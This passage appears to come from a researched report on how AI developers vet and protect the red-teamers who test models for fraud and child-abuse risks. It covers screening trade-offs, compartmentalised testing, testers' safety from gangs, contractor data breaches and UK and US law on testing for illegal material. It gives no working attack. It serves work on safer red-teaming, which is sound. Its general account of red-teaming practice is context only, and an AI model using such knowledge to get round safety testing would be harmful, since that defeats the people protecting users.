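The same warning signs could easily count against honest testers. IntelFusions points out that a VPN, which hides a user's location, proves nothing by itself. An investigator who is afraid of a gang has a good reason to use one, and if she also has a day job, she may well test at midnight. A vendor that sees these signs should therefore call her rather than close her account.

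### Those who know most

Strict vetting is hardest on people who learned about a crime from the inside. Koorimannil, for example, can't provide an employer's reference for the time he was held captive. A survivor whose captors kept his passport may have no identity document to upload, and if the police charged him before they understood that he was a victim, the charge may still appear in a background check. Duncan Okindo was held captive in KK Park and did not belong to the US-designated militia that protects it, but a nervous compliance officer might still reject him after seeing the compound's name on his application.

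An example with invented numbers shows how general screening can shut out honest applicants. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 applicants intend to misuse the work, and that a check catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. It stops eight of the ten and lets two through, but also rejects about 500 honest applicants. If 20 of the honest applicants are scam-centre survivors, and the check rejects half of them because they are missing papers, the developer loses ten of the people it would find hardest to replace.

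The eight may be worth it if the job gives access to a model without safeguards, but not if the tester only reads a released model's answers and explains why one of them would deceive a victim. A dishonest tester would learn little from that job that she couldn't learn by using the model through her own account.

People from heavily sanctioned countries have a different problem, which they can't solve by being honest. US sanctions generally stop an American company from paying someone who lives in Iran for this kind of work, unless an exemption or a licence applies. An Iranian journalist who lives in Stockholm is usually free to take the job, and she may know a great deal about Iranian influence operations. A filter based on nationality or birthplace could still reject her, and the developer would lose her knowledge without complying any better with the law. Her knowledge will also become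 outdated the longer she is away, so she may need contacts inside Iran, who could be in danger if anyone identified them.

No AI developer appears to have published terms for employing a former fraudster or scam-centre survivor as a red-teamer. But journalists have consulted such people. AP interviewed scammers and victims about the compounds, and McKenzie interviewed Jasmine. These sources shared what they knew without getting access to an unreleased model.

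Kevin Mitnick spent nearly five years in American custody for computer crimes. A court restricted his use of computers for the first three years after his release, and he later ran a consultancy that companies paid to test their defences. One case is little evidence of how often hiring former offenders goes well, but it suggests that it is sensible to increase their access as they earn trust.

A developer could start with a paid interview and no access. If that went well, it could ask the person to judge answers from a model already on sale, and only later consider anything more sensitive. A survivors' charity or a police liaison officer could vouch for someone who has no ordinary references. The contract should leave survivors free to tell their own stories, since a broad NDA could stop them from talking about their captivity.

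### Other ways to get the knowledge

Bank and police investigators are the easiest substitutes to vet, because their employers can confirm their experience and they could lose their careers if they leak. But they usually see a crime after it has happened, and their employers' case files are confidential. They may know exactly where the money went but very little about what the scammer said to the victim early in a romance scam.

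Journalists often know that part, because they talk to victims and gang members. But reporters make their living by publishing, so they may not be able to accept an agreement like OpenAI's, which covers even communications. A developer could agree in advance that the reporter will keep a working jailbreak secret but may report on how the company responded. People who run helplines for victims are another good choice. They may hear of a new trick before it reaches a court or a newspaper, though they owe their callers confidentiality and may know little about how the gang is organised.

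Some experts can help without joining a red team. C4ADS examined the scam compounds' software for its own investigation. According to *Before the First Click* (Kolobrodova, 2026), this work led OpenAI to cut off one of the scam tools from its models. C4ADS needed no secret access to a model for this. A developer that publishes an address for such reports, and answers them, can learn from people it could never hire.

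Splitting the work is the most promising way to include people who can't pass every check. A survivor could describe how a scam unfolds, a vetted employee could attack the model, and an investigator could judge the results. Very few people would see the complete findings. In another invented example, each person who sees them has a 0.5% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63% with 200 such people and about 1.5% with three.

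The drawback is that a fraud often looks harmless in pieces. A courteous letter, a list of banks and a script for a video call may each seem acceptable to someone who sees only that piece. At least one person with local knowledge has to see them together, and that person should get the most careful vetting. Spending a week on that check makes more sense than spending ten minutes on each of 200 people.

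Splitting also takes time. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, has to do it for legal reasons. Its engineers rely on outside partners whom the law allows to store and review abuse material. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes one of them as saying this "limits the velocity" of the work, because the engineers must wait for feedback when a model performs badly. A fraud team would have fewer legal obstacles but some of the same waiting.

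### Gangs and leaked records

Vetting protects the developer from testers, but testers also need protection, because criminals may retaliate against people who help to stop them. Kolobrodova's examples concern investigators, not red-teamers. In one, a Bulgarian spy ring targeted Christo Grozev over his research on Russia. An investigator who is paid to test models could face a similar danger if a gang she used to pursue learned about her work.

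Before C4ADS opened the scam tools, it listed four technical risks to its staff. A website's owner can recognise a visitor's computer by details such as its fonts, screen size and time zone. The site's records can also show that the visitor came from the office of a nonprofit that publishes investigations. The site or software may carry malicious code, and a researcher's private browsing may get mixed with the investigation.

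A red-teamer who only talks to a chatbot on the developer's own site faces little of this. She faces more if she visits a gang's fake bank site to check whether the gang has changed its method. A developer that expects such research should give her a separate computer, accounts with no link to her name and an internet connection that doesn't trace back to her home, so that she doesn't have to buy them out of her pay of $21 an hour.

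The vendor's files are another danger, because vetting requires people to hand over what a gang would need to find them. In April 2026 Mercor confirmed a data breach. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes, and the data on a leak site allegedly included videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Alger (2026), in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic, Confirms Data Breach*. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's account of one complaint, lists about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including résumés and US Social Security numbers, and about three terabytes of video and identity data, including interview recordings and government identity documents.

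Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks of a data breach. According to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), the exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. These are allegations, and they concern Mercor's contractors in general, not just red-teamers. But a screenshot of a red-teaming session could reveal both the attack and who carried it out, so a vendor that collects screenshots to catch account sharing may itself create an information hazard.

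If the vendor's identity records are stolen, the investigator in Hyderabad cannot replace her face as she could a password. The vendor could reduce this risk by deleting the video and the copy of her passport once she has passed, and keeping only the date and result of the check. It would still need her tax details, but it could store them apart from her work and give the client a number instead of her name. Deleting the documents would make it harder to compare them later for signs of fraud, as someone could have done in the Huntress case, but that seems acceptable to protect people who test models on organised crime.

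### When the test itself is illegal

Some testing can expose a red-teamer to prosecution. The workers at Covalen who feared that they were creating abuse material had reason to ask whether they were breaking the law. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that creating or possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse is already a crime in the UK. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office accepted that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could make such images, or put them at significant legal risk if they tried.

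The Crime and Policing Act 2026 could give testers a legal defence, but not automatically. Since 29 June, section 111 has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for authorised people who test whether technology can produce certain illegal material. A tester is protected only if the regulations are in place and an authorisation covers her. The government has said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that it will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove abuse images from the internet. A contractor who works from home should therefore ask whether her client's authorisation extends to her.

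The regulations may set conditions, charge fees, allow the minister to withdraw an authorisation, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. A Home Office minister promised the House of Lords rigorous conditions and mandatory safeguards, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. This strict vetting comes with a legal benefit, and it seems right for material that is illegal even to hold. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the permission to test but objects that the law doesn't require developers to test.

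Most of the offences that the Act's new defences can cover concern sexual images, but they also include possessing written advice on how to abuse children, so a tester who works only with text may need protection too. The Act's list contains no fraud, weapons or terrorism offences. Fraud offences generally depend on an intention to cheat someone, so an honest tester is much safer there. A developer should still get legal advice on weapons and terrorism before it asks anyone to collect dangerous instructions. British authorisation would also not be a defence for a tester in India.

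American testers have less protection. Mithani reported in September 2025 that federal law had no exemption for testing whether a model can make child abuse material. Arkansas had one, but it could not protect anyone from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has argued for a narrow federal "safe harbour" to protect responsible testers. She was still calling on Congress to pass one in early 2026, according to Newser. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks state legislatures for a good-faith safe harbour, which would help with state charges but not federal ones.

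Offenders might pose as testers to get legal cover from a safe harbour. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would exclude most impostors, but it might also exclude marketplace testers, whose contracts are with the vendor and not the developer. Congress could avoid excluding them by explicitly covering vendors' workers in the law.

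Until the law is clearer, companies can test for related behaviour that is legal. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from an industry group, recommends using experts to decide what a team can test directly and where it needs a lawful substitute. It accepts that this limits what the tests can reveal. It also advises companies to plan for unintended illegal output. The group has written a standard form for reporting such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. The form explains that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which should help the police treat the report correctly. A contractor working alone at home needs the name of someone she can call at once if such an image appears, and written instructions not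 to copy it or send it to anyone for a second opinion.
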